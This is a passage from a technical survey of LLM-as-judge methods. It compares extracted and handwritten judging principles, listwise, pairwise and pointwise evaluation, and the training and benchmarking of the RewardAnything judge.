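The columns of E are the embeddings of the criteria, |R| is their number, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. For a single criterion with an embedding of length one, C is about 0.80. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves C at 0.80, while adding one with an entirely unrelated embedding raises it to 1.10. If a third duplicates either of those two, C falls to 1.07. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises C the most and stops when the gain is negligible. In the experiment, it stopped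 after seven batches of ten pairs, with about 60 criteria, which the researchers grouped under five headings.

They also gave the judge two prompts that people had written for the chat benchmarks Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was as follows:

| Criteria in the prompt | RewardBench2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.55% | 82.47% |
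| Handwritten, MT-Bench | 74.29% | 80.63% |
| Handwritten, Arena-Hard | 83.22% | 82.92% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 82.57% | 83.54% |
| Xie and colleagues | 82.27% | 86.26% |

On RewardBench2, one of the handwritten prompts did best and the other did worse than no criteria. The content of the criteria evidently matters more than whether a person or a model wrote them. Xie and colleagues' lead in the last column comes mostly from one benchmark, JudgeBench. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, that lead shrinks to 0.15 percentage points over Inverse Constitutional AI. The criteria helped a stronger judge less, raising Claude 4 Sonnet's score on RewardBench2 only from 86.70% to 86.90%.

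When the researchers left the first draft unrevised, Qwen3-32B reached 79.84% on RewardBench2, so more than half of the total gain came from criteria that no one had tested against the labels. This supports using a simple tool like AutoPrinciple. Revision without testing raised the score to 81.98%, close to the full method, but on another benchmark, RM-Bench, only revision with testing helped. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the same approach to images. It generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether they support the label before a model groups them.

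### What the labels leave out

A principle can predict labels well without being the annotators' reason for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both answers, the assistant says it doesn't understand and asks for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer answer, so a model might infer a principle favouring detail. But the annotator had written that the shorter answer seemed a little snarky and dismissive, especially in asking the user to rephrase "in English".

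Extraction can also turn an annotator's bad habit into a rule. When Findeis and colleagues searched three datasets for biases, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the labels it applied to in two of them. A person can see such a principle on a list and delete it, whereas the same habit would stay hidden in the weights of a reward model that learned it from the pairs.

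Preference data also covers rare but serious problems poorly. If annotators see only harmless answers, their labels contain no information about harm. Bell and colleagues found safety-related words in 2.5% of the reasons annotators gave for their labels, but in 10.7% of the statements in which people described the values they wanted AI to follow.

They therefore drew half of their constitution from annotators' written reasons and half from such statements of values. Of 51 people who compared it with a constitution from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred it for themselves. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the values, but all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, which suggests that the values explain the preference. Models trained on the two constitutions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and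 social bias. On 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the new constitution and in 37% from the other. They classified the responses themselves, so this result needs an independent check.

### Criteria written for each question

A fixed list of principles can't cover everything a user might ask for. If someone wants a character description of fewer than two paragraphs, a principle about vivid language won't rule out an answer that is too long. A judge that writes principles for each question can include the length limit, which is why the judge in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* writes its own.

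How well the method works depends heavily on which model writes the criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara found that a judge trained to reason about preferences became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. A judge that reads the answers before writing its criteria can also tailor the criteria to favor one answer. Yu and colleagues object that people with different needs can reasonably rank the same answers differently, and that a judge that chooses its own principles has no information about whose needs to serve.

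*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, combines this approach with extraction. A model compared the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt and wrote two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which restate explicit demands such as a length limit, and principles, which describe more general qualities. The researchers kept the criteria only if a model applying them chose the answer labelled as preferred. On the resulting data, covering 35,700 prompts, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write criteria from the question alone and the other to judge by them. The trained pair averaged 70.1% on ten tests, while the untrained Qwen3-8B, doing both jobs, averaged 57.7%. For the character description, the trained judge rejected the answer that broke the paragraph limit, while two other judges chose it for its detail.

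The same paper shows that larger models can benefit without such training. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the criteria and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged, average accuracy across the ten tests was 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for direct judging. Most of these tests concern precise instructions, where criteria for each question help most, but on ordinary chat accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A developer could sensibly keep its general principles fixed and have a model add only the explicit demands of each question.

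### Which wording works?

Yu and colleagues tested the wording of principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a short, correct answer is paired with a longer, better formatted wrong one. They used their own model, RewardAnything, as the judge. In one series of principles they varied the priority between correctness and length, and in another they varied the clarity of the principle.

The first series had five principles, which told the judge to consider only length, put length first, weigh length and correctness equally, put correctness first, or consider only correctness. "Correctness only" gave an accuracy of 82.5%. "Focus more on correctness; consider length only if correctness is equal" gave 81.6%, so the judge could take a second goal into account with little loss of accuracy, as long as the principle ranked the goals. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave both goals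 equal weight.

In the second series, the vague principle was "Good responses are preferred." The next one listed two objectives, accuracy and detail, without ranking them. The last ranked correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and added that a correct, concise answer is always better than an incorrect, detailed one. This structured version did best. The unranked list sometimes did worse than the vague principle, which the researchers attribute to the judge having to balance the competing goals itself.

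In these test cases, the wrong answer is the more detailed one, so a principle that favors detail gives the judge a reason to pick it. The structured version describes exactly this kind of case and includes a rule for deciding it, so its success reflects the content of that rule as well as the clarity of the wording. The experiment is also limited to a single judge and a single benchmark. Still, the advice to identify cases where two goals conflict and write down which takes priority is sound.

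Take a shop whose assistant answers customers. It gives refunds for 30 days and exchanges for 60, and the judge has this policy in its prompt as context. The developer might start with a vague principle and rewrite it like this:

> *Before.* Answers should be helpful and concise.
>
> *After.* An answer that contradicts the shop's policy ranks below any answer that agrees with the policy, even if the contradicting answer is friendlier or more thorough. Among answers that agree with the policy, prefer the one that best explains what the customer can still do. If two are about equally good at this, prefer the shorter one.

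A customer asks whether she can return a pair of shoes after six weeks. The first answer is "No, it's too late for a refund." The second says the refund period is over but she can still exchange the shoes at any branch. The third promises her a refund. Under the old principle, a judge could pick the first answer as concise or the third as helpful. Under the new one, the judge rejects the third because it contradicts the refund policy, then chooses the second over the first.

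The new version is about eight times as long, but each added sentence settles a conflict that the old version left to the judge.

### When principles conflict

In theory, a strict order of priority settles every conflict between principles. It works well when the first principle is a condition that an answer either meets or fails, such as agreeing with the shop's policy, but badly when that principle is a matter of degree. For example, two long answers are rarely equally clear, so a judge that must put clarity first will almost never reach the second principle, and would choose a slightly clearer answer over a far more useful one.

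The remedy is to put the conditions first and define a tie loosely for everything else, as the shop's principle does with "about equally good". One principle in Yu and colleagues' experiment also defines a tie loosely, telling the judge to consider correctness if two responses are "the same or very similar in length". When two goals matter equally, a developer can describe typical cases and say which answer should win, because an instruction to balance the goals leaves the trade-off to the judge.

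Extracting principles from pooled labels can hide disagreements between groups of people. Findeis and colleagues extracted separate principles for two groups of participants in the PRISM dataset, born in different parts of the world. One group seemed to want concise answers, while the other often seemed to prefer more detailed descriptions. The finding is tentative because the researchers had only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, with no separate test data. But if a developer pooled the labels of two such groups, principles about length might cancel out, or the larger group's preference might become the rule for everyone. Better wording can't resolve this disagreement, so the developer has to choose one preference, let users choose, or keep separate lists.

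### Who has the authority to write them?

With handwritten principles, it is clear who made the choices. When principles are extracted, the choices are shared among the people who labelled the answers, the developer who selected the samples, and the model that summarised the candidates. RM-Gallery's summarising prompt instructs the model to focus on recurring candidates, so a concern that comes up in one sample out of ten will probably disappear, however serious it is. Bell and colleagues, who work with people's statements of values, use a grouping method designed to keep each sizeable group's values represented.

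Even so, they describe their constitution as only a candidate and recommend that developers check with the people concerned before training a model on it. Its scores measure how well the principles fit the data, but a high score doesn't show consent, because the people who supplied the data have never seen the principles.

Their survey also suggests that those people need to see the whole list of principles. Most participants who saw the two constitutions in full had a clear favourite, but when another 50 rated principles from both one at a time, there was no statistically significant difference in how much they agreed with them. People who approve each principle separately may never notice that the list lacks one on safety, or that two of its principles conflict. The list should also show the order of priority, preferably next to a few cases where that order decides which answer is chosen.

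## Why compare all the answers at once?

A judge can score eight answers to one prompt separately in 8 calls, compare every pair in 28 calls, or read the whole list in 1. In general, n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so sixteen answers require 120 pairwise calls, while a listwise judge still needs only one. Showing each pair in both orders, a common precaution against position bias, doubles the number of pairwise calls.

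The number of calls only roughly indicates how much text the judge processes, because a call with eight answers is longer than a call with two. Every call also repeats the scenario, the principles and the query. The table assumes 400 words for this shared part and 300 for each answer. In a knockout, answers meet in pairs and the losers drop out. In repeated picking, the judge picks the best answer, the program removes it, and the judge picks again from the rest.

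| Method | Calls | Words the judge reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 8 | 5,600 | A score for each answer |
| Every pair | 28 | 28,000 | A count of wins for each answer |
| Knockout | 7 | 7,000 | The winner |
| One pick from the list | 1 | 2,800 | The winner |
| One ranking of the list | 1 | 2,800 | A full ranking |
| Repeated picking | 7 | 13,300 | A full ranking |

Comparing the answers in one list is cheaper than scoring them separately only because the judge reads the shared part once instead of eight times. If each answer had 2,000 words, the judge would read 19,200 words to score them separately and 16,400 to compare them in a list, a saving of about 15%. These counts exclude the reasoning the judge writes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) gives list prices for three current judges, and all three cost five or six times as much per token written as per token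 read. In either format, a judge that writes a long analysis of every answer can therefore cost more for its output than for its input.

*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) reports the cost and time of ranking 15 items in a narrow engineering task. Ranking them in one call cost $0.02 and took 98 seconds. Comparing all 105 pairs cost $0.47 and took 2,545 seconds. The two rankings were about equally close to the reference ranking, with correlations of 0.864 for the list and 0.854 for the pairs. The pairs needed 105 times as many calls but cost only about 24 times as much, because each call was shorter. The total time averages about 24 seconds per pair, which suggests that the calls ran one after another. Pairs don't depend on each other, so a developer could run them all at once and might get the result sooner than from the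 list, but the pairs would still cost $0.47.

### How much a verdict can convey

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely outcomes. A pick from eight answers has eight possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Eight answers can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. The pick carries fewer than 3 bits if the developer could have guessed the winner in advance.

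Comparing every pair of eight answers produces 28 verdicts of one bit each. These verdicts overlap, so a ranking contains less information than 28 bits. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, a consistent judge must also prefer A to C. Only 40,320 of the roughly 268 million possible sets of verdicts correspond to a ranking. The extra verdicts still help correct errors. Each answer takes part in seven comparisons, so one careless verdict seldom changes which answer has the most wins. If the judge instead makes a single pick from all eight answers, there are no other verdicts to offset a careless choice.

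Eight scores on a scale from 1 to 10 could carry up to 26.6 bits of information, including how good each answer is and how far apart the answers are. In practice, judges tend to use only a few of the ten values.

### Repeated picking and knockouts

A developer can use a judge that only picks the best answer to produce a full ranking. The judge picks the best of eight answers, and the program ranks that answer first and removes it from the list. The judge then picks the best of the remaining seven, and the process repeats until the seventh pick, between the last two answers, settles seventh and eighth place. Ranking eight answers this way takes seven calls, and ranking n answers takes n − 1. Together, the seven picks give log₂ 8 + log₂ 7 + … + log₂ 2 = log₂ 8! ≈ 15.3 bits, the same amount of information as a full ranking.

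Asking for the whole ranking in one call takes much less compute than asking the judge to pick the best remaining answer again and again. Repeated picking makes sense when the judge is reliable at finding the best answer but less reliable at ordering the rest, or when the developer only wants the top few and can stop early. It also limits the damage from an oversight, because a judge that misses the best answer on the first call will probably pick it on the second.

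A knockout among n answers takes n − 1 calls, because each comparison eliminates one answer and all but one must be eliminated. With eight answers, there are four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. A knockout picks a winner but doesn't rank the other answers reliably, because the second-best answer may lose to the best one in the first round. The best answer also has to win three times in a row. If the judge prefers it to any other answer 90% of the time, the chance of that is only 0.9³, or about 73%.

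The rounds can also use short lists. With eight answers, a judge can pick the best from each of two lists of four and then compare the two winners. This takes three calls, and no prompt contains more than four answers. It is a sensible compromise when all eight answers would make the prompt too long.

### Seeing the differences

Some faults are hard to notice in an answer by itself. In the shoe example, "No, it's too late for a refund" seems complete until the judge reads another answer that offers an exchange. A careful pointwise judge could notice the omission by checking the shop's policy in the prompt, but the second answer makes it much easier to see.

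Comparing the answers together also removes the need for a consistent scale. A pointwise judge scores each of eight answers in a separate call, without seeing the others, so 7 out of 10 has to represent the same quality every time. A coarse scale hides inconsistent scoring because many answers get the same score. Subramanian had four general-purpose judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, score 16 answers per prompt on 300 prompts in maths, science, coding and following instructions. On a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 answers tied for the top score on average. With ties split evenly, Opus picked a correct answer for 67.3% of the prompts, compared with 47.5% for random choice. On a scale from 1 to 100, only two to four answers tied, and Opus reached 90.7%. The prompt for the 100-point scale also told the judges to use the whole range so that different answers would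 get different scores, which may account for part of the improvement. Pointwise scores can therefore work well for choosing the best answer, but only on a fine scale.

A third argument for lists is that judges can be inconsistent when they compare answers in pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and judges that score one answer higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats agreement between scores and direct comparisons as itself a test of a judge's reliability.

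Cycles can arise even when the judge applies its principles correctly. Suppose accuracy, clarity and brevity count equally, and whichever answer is better on two of the three wins a comparison:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose answer A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. In a knockout, the winner would then depend on which two answers were compared first. Ranking the principles by priority prevents this cycle. With accuracy first, the ranking is A, B, C.

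A single ranking can't contain a cycle, because the judge has to put the answers in some order. That guarantees a usable result but doesn't resolve the conflict between the principles. When they carry equal weight, the judge may rank A first, then rank C first after the developer shuffles the list. Pairwise verdicts would have shown the conflict as a cycle.

Human judgements conflict in the same way. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about videos. They combined the annotators' choices into 57,998 preferences between pairs of answers, then had to drop 22% of these to eliminate cycles, which they attribute to disagreements between annotators.

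How much a cycle matters depends on how close its answers are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links a judge's inconsistency to how close the two answers are, and argues that the comparisons behind most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. If three answers are almost equally good, a cycle among them does little harm, since any of the three is an acceptable pick.

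### What a list leaves out

A longer prompt gives the judge more opportunities to miss something. In a list of eight, a false date in the sixth answer is one detail among thousands of words, and the judge must still remember it when reaching a verdict. Subramanian measured the effect of length on pairs of answers to questions about long documents. Kev-4B, a small judge that can run on a laptop, was right in 78% of cases with about 4,000 tokens of context and in 59% with about 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81% up to 64,000 tokens. These prompts were long because of the documents, not the number of answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about lists, but it suggests that long lists are a bigger risk for small judges. Two of the models in the study also have a hard limit of 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the longest cases.

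A listwise verdict also doesn't measure how good the answers are overall. If a developer trains a policy for a month and collects one pick from every list of answers, each list has exactly one winner throughout, so the picks can't show whether the answers have improved. Pointwise scores, given to each answer separately, could show this, since the average might rise from 5 to 7. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has judges mark students' solutions to maths problems, notes that pointwise scoring is particularly important where a judgement has to be absolute, as in grading and educational feedback. A student's mark shouldn't depend on other students' work. RM-Gallery's documentation similarly suggests pointwise judging for checks of grammar, length and format, and listwise judging for best-of-n.

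Rankings also don't show how far apart the answers are. Scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1 show two good answers and two bad ones, but they give the same ranking as scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. A listwise judge can keep some of this information by scoring every answer in the same call, as Liu and colleagues' judge does. An answer's score may still depend on the other answers in the list, because a decent answer can look better in a weak list than in a strong one.

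### One list or six pairs

Yang and colleagues gave 13 judges the same lists of four answers in two formats. In one, the judge compared all six pairs and the answer with the most wins was the pick. In the other, the judge read all four answers and picked the best directly. There were 240 lists about images and 495 about videos, and people had supplied the preferences that determined the best answer. The following five judges include the largest gain and the two largest losses on images:

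| Judge | Images, six pairs | Images, one list | Videos, six pairs | Videos, one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, making six calls to compare the answers in pairs gave no benefit over one call with the full list. Across all 13 judges, the median change from pairs to a list was a loss of 1.2 percentage points on images, well within chance for 240 lists. A developer with a strong general model can therefore normally use the list and save the money.

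The two large losses are harder to explain. R1-Reward is a specialised reward model that normally compares two answers, so a list of four is an unfamiliar task for it. But LLaVA-Critic, another specialised judge, did slightly better with lists. InternVL3-78B lost 13 points on images and nothing on videos, although it is the largest open model in the comparison. Neither size nor specialisation reliably predicts which judges can handle a list, so testing both formats on a few hundred labelled lists is worthwhile before switching.

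### A list or single scores

The same paper compares single scores with a list in a reward model that outputs only numbers. Instead of scoring each answer in a separate pass, Yang and colleagues put all the answers into one sequence, with a special token between them, and read off a score at the end of each answer. Training raises the probability of the best answer, which for a list of N is

exp(r_best) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_N))

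With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model receives no principles and writes no reasoning, so the experiment isolates the effect of giving it the answers together better than a test with written verdicts could.

Both versions were trained on 73,000 preference samples, starting from two small models that can process images and video. Across six benchmarks, the joint version of Molmo2-4B averaged 64.8% and the single-answer version 54.0%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%. Qwen's single-answer version did better on all three image benchmarks that use pairs of answers, but its joint version was better at picking from four answers, scoring 58.8% against 49.6% on images and 47.5% against 40.6% on videos. Seeing the answers together therefore helped most consistently when there were more than two to compare.

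The model reads the answers from left to right, so its score for each one can take earlier answers into account but not later ones. The researchers shuffled the answers during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position.

Scoring four answers jointly was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them in four separate passes for videos, and about twice as fast for images. A video takes up most of the prompt, and joint scoring processes it only once. The researchers also trained a policy with each reward model, using GRPO and groups of four answers. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, the policy's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scores and to 55.8% with single scores. They tested accuracy only on lists of up to four answers, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds for longer lists.

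Subramanian's comparison is closer to a principle-based judge, because every prompt gives the judge a short set of principles in order of priority, with correctness first, then the user's explicit instructions, then helpfulness. Most of the judges are decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about a text by giving each option a probability, without writing any text. The first decision model was Jev, from TypeSafe. On 300 prompts from RewardBench2, fourteen decision models picked the best of four answers from a list. They also judged each answer separately, using a checklist of six general yes/no questions and three to six more that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for that prompt.

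The three strongest models did better with the list, though not by a statistically significant margin. DReX-Max, for example, reached 87.0% with the list and 84.7% with the checklist. The other eleven did better with the checklist, and for four of them the gain was significant, between 11 and 14 percentage points. The smallest model, Kev-4B, reached 57.3% with the list and 71.0% with the checklist.

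However, the checklist changes two things at once, by separating the answers and adding criteria specific to the prompt. When Kev-4B judged each answer separately, it reached 65.3% with one yes/no question about overall quality, but only 56.7% with a score from 1 to 6, about the same as with the list. It reached 70.3% with the questions written for the prompt and none of the general ones. Better criteria seem to explain much of the gain, and a listwise prompt could include the same criteria.

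Prices differ far more between judges than between formats. At Jev's rates, 1,000 judgements by Kev-4B cost $0.09 with a single reading of the list and $0.34 with the checklist. Haiku cost $0.29 and picked the correct answer from the list 76.2% of the time, so it was cheaper and more accurate than Kev-4B with the checklist. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 87.8% for $6.45, and Opus 5.5 reached 88.7% for $14.76.

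### Small judges and long lists

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for small judges in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. They tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench2, each with four answers and no principles. Scoring each answer separately, which takes four calls, averaged 17.3% accuracy. Comparing answers in pairs averaged 19.7%, and comparing all four at once averaged 21.0% despite severe position bias. All three averages were below the 25% expected from picking at random.

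Results below chance suggest that many verdicts were tied, unreadable or missing. The researchers limited every judge's output to 512 tokens, and on maths questions three of the four Qwen3 models scored below 5% with lists, probably because they reached the limit before naming a winner. In Subramanian's tests, the newer Qwen3.5-4B picked correctly from lists of four in 72.3% of cases when it gave only a verdict and in 85.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Those tests used different samples and prompts, and the prompts included principles, but a small model can evidently judge a list if it has enough tokens to reason. Across the tests with reasoning, a typical judgement took nearly two minutes on a laptop.

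Wang, Brahman and colleagues propose FLIP, an alternative for small models. The model takes one answer and predicts the instruction that produced it. The answer's score is the word overlap between the predicted instruction and the real one. FLIP averaged 34.5% accuracy, twice that of ordinary single scores. It can't replace a principle-based judge, though, because it doesn't use any principles and would give a low score to a polite refusal of a dangerous request.

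The researchers also had five small judges choose among 16 answers from the same model. FLIP did best, followed by scoring each answer separately. Comparing answers in lists or pairs did worse, and in some cases the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew. Answers from one model are often very similar, so a small judge has to find slight differences in a very long prompt. This is the clearest case in which comparing a whole list works less well than scoring each answer separately, and training and best-of-n usually produce lists of this kind.

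Single scores also have an advantage when each answer is either right or wrong. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference solution for each of 180 maths and science problems, then had Jev check 16 answers against it one at a time. The top-scoring answer was correct for 90.8% of the problems, at half a cent per problem. GPT-5.6 with reasoning, scoring the same answers without a reference, reached 91.2% at about eight cents per problem. On RewardBench2, where many prompts have no single correct answer, checking against a reference was less accurate than using the checklist for eleven of the fourteen decision models.

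## How is a judge trained to apply principles it has not seen?

Small judges often do badly with lists, but most of those tested so far were not trained to rank lists by a stated principle. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything, a judge they published in June 2025, to do this. It has 8 billion parameters and is built on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. It reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a ranking from best to worst. To see whether it could apply principles it had not seen in training, they trained it on 150 of their 200 handwritten principles and tested it on the other 50.

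### Lists written to a principle

For each pairing of a principle with a prompt, ten language models from six families wrote an answer. The researchers told each model to try to follow the principle. Some models did this well and others badly, which gave the judge something to rank. The training set has about 4,000 such lists, which Yu and colleagues count as 173,000 preference pairs. (Ten answers form 45 pairs, so most lists must have been nearly complete.)

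With this design, a judge can get many pairs right without using the principle, because a stronger model usually both follows the principle better and writes the better answer in general. This shortcut was less reliable on SALMON's training data, where the better of two responses could change with the principles.

The training settings also cap the whole prompt at 2,048 tokens. After the principle and instructions, that leaves fewer than 200 tokens per answer in a list of ten, so the training didn't cover ranking ten long essays.

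### Merging four rankings into one

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the lists. Each model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked the whole list. An algorithm searches the four rankings for the longest run of answers whose order enough of the models support (three out of four, for example). This run becomes the core of the consensus.

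An invented case shows what happens when the models disagree.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All four models rank A above C and C above D, but they split evenly on B, so the agreed run is A, C, D. The published pseudocode then adds the leftover answers to the end of the ranking and copies all the scores from the model that supplied the run, which here is model 1 because the algorithm checks it first. B comes last in the consensus ranking even though it has the highest consensus score. If the algorithm had started with model 3, the ranking would be the same, but B would have a score of 1.

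The pseudocode is also less strict than the text. Yu and colleagues write that the models must support every pair in the run, but the pseudocode checks only neighbouring pairs. If models 1, 2 and 3 support A over B, and models 2, 3 and 4 support B over C, only models 2 and 3 are certain to support A over C. Such cases may be rare, but nobody knows how rare because people checked the test lists and not the training lists.

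### Rewarding a verdict

Yu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, with the judge in the policy's place. It writes 20 verdicts on the same list, and each verdict earns the reward

r = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks whether the output has substantial reasoning in the right place, can be parsed by a program, includes both scores and a ranking, scores every answer, and gives scores that agree with the ranking. The accuracy part compares the verdict with the consensus and treats some mistakes as worse than others. Yu and colleagues give the example of three answers whose true scores are 5, 2 and 1. Swapping the first two is a serious error because it puts a poor answer above a good one, while swapping the last two hardly matters.

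The paper doesn't give the formula for this penalty. The simplest one that fits its description adds up the score gaps of all the pairs in the wrong order and divides by the total of all the gaps. If A, B and C have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, the gaps are 3 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 1 for B and C, for a total of 8. A verdict's score is 1 minus the penalty. For comparison, the table also gives Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The advantages assume that the judge wrote only these four verdicts and that nothing else affected the reward.

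| Verdict | Penalty | Score | Advantage | Kendall's τ | Advantage with τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.15 |
| A, C, B | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| B, A, C | 3/8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| C, B, A | 8/8 | 0 | −1.62 | −1 | −1.61 |

Kendall's τ gives the two single swaps the same reward, and training would encourage both a little. Training with the weighted penalty clearly encourages the harmless swap while neither encouraging nor discouraging the harmful one.

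The full accuracy reward adds three parts. One gives partial credit for scores close to the true ones, another compares the mean and spread of the scores with those of the consensus, and the last combines Kendall's τ with a check on the top ranks. When Yu and colleagues replaced these graded signals with a reward only for exact matches, accuracy on their benchmark fell from 81.9% to 78.2%. Exact matches are rare, so most verdicts in a group would receive no reward and the judge would learn little from them.

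The format reward doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. In the paper's sample output, the user asks how best to steal a PlayStation, and the principle requires gentle teasing. The judge gives a score of 1 to a humourless refusal that suggests legal alternatives and a 2 to an answer that lists tools for prying the console open, yet it ranks the refusal higher. A developer would therefore favour a different answer depending on whether they used the scores or the ranking.

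### RABench

Yu and colleagues tested the judge on RABench, a benchmark they built in the same way from the 50 reserved principles and from prompts in RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. RABench has 1,002 rankings about chat, code, safety and maths. Two people checked whether each consensus ranking reflected the principle, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

The two annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

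κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high here, at about 74%, because both annotators accepted most of the rankings, and two people who nearly always say yes will often agree even if neither reads carefully. A kappa of 0.57 is respectable for a subjective task. But the annotators only approved or rejected a finished ranking, which is easier to agree on than a ranking each person makes from scratch.

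RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and 80.7% for DeepSeek-V3. The best reward model that outputs only a number reached 71.4%. RewardAnything's accuracy varied little with the type of principle, from 81.1% for structure to 84.2% for content. So a small judge came within a percentage point of a much larger general model on principles that were absent from its training. Those principles were still of the same kind as the training ones, because the same people wrote all 200 in the same style and under the same five headings.

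RewardAnything's gain over Qwen3-8B is probably smaller than it looks. If a judge ranks every answer without ties, its Kendall's τ must equal twice its accuracy minus one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 fit this rule almost exactly, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy implies a τ of 0.43 and its reported τ is 0.53. This is most likely because about a tenth of its verdicts were missing or unreadable and were counted as zero in both averages. Zero is the lowest possible accuracy but the middle of the range for τ. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its readable verdicts would then be about 80%, compared with about 83% for RewardAnything. Yu and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it gives a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same mismatch, so missing verdicts may also explain why it scored only 72.8%. The paper doesn't report failures, so this explanation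 is uncertain. If it's right, training mainly taught the judge to finish its verdict in the required form, which is useful, and did less to teach it to follow principles.

A more basic problem is that some of the models being tested helped to create the labels. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed to the consensus, and Yu and colleagues then tested all three against it. GPT-4.1's score of 82.5% therefore partly measures its agreement with itself. RewardAnything has a similar advantage because it trained on the consensus of the same four models, so any preferences they share count as correct in both the training and the test. If all four mistake long answers for thorough ones, the judge learns the same mistake and the benchmark counts it as correct. The human check catches it only if the mistake is obvious and an annotator is willing to reject a plausible ranking. Models from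 the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families also wrote some of the answers. The 81.9% is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can imitate the panel under new principles, but much weaker evidence that people who hold those principles would rank the answers in the same way.

### Removing one part at a time

Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy on RABench after changing single parts of the method.

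| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No format reward | 78.5% |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Pairs instead of lists in training | 73.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

A judge that never saw a principle still got 67.4% of the pairs right, which confirms that general quality and adherence to the principles go together in these lists. The principles account for the remaining 14.5 points. They mattered most for code, where accuracy without them fell to 57.5%.

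Removing the judge's reasoning reduced accuracy most in maths, where it fell by 14 points, from 79.6% to 65.3%, compared with 7 points in chat. These effects are larger than those Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2, as would be expected for a judge trained to reason before ranking.

Judges trained on pairs perform worse, which supports training on lists, although other factors may contribute to the drop. With only two answers, the reward loses most of its gradation because a verdict on a single pair is either right or wrong. If a judge trained on pairs is then given lists, it also faces a task it wasn't trained on.

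Supervised fine-tuning did worse than no training. Yu and colleagues think the model memorised its examples instead of learning a general skill. But by their description, the training examples contain the consensus scores and ranking without any reasoning, so the judge may have learned to skip the reasoning, and the table shows how much worse judges do without it. Separating the two explanations would require testing a judge fine-tuned on written reasoning.

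### An outside check

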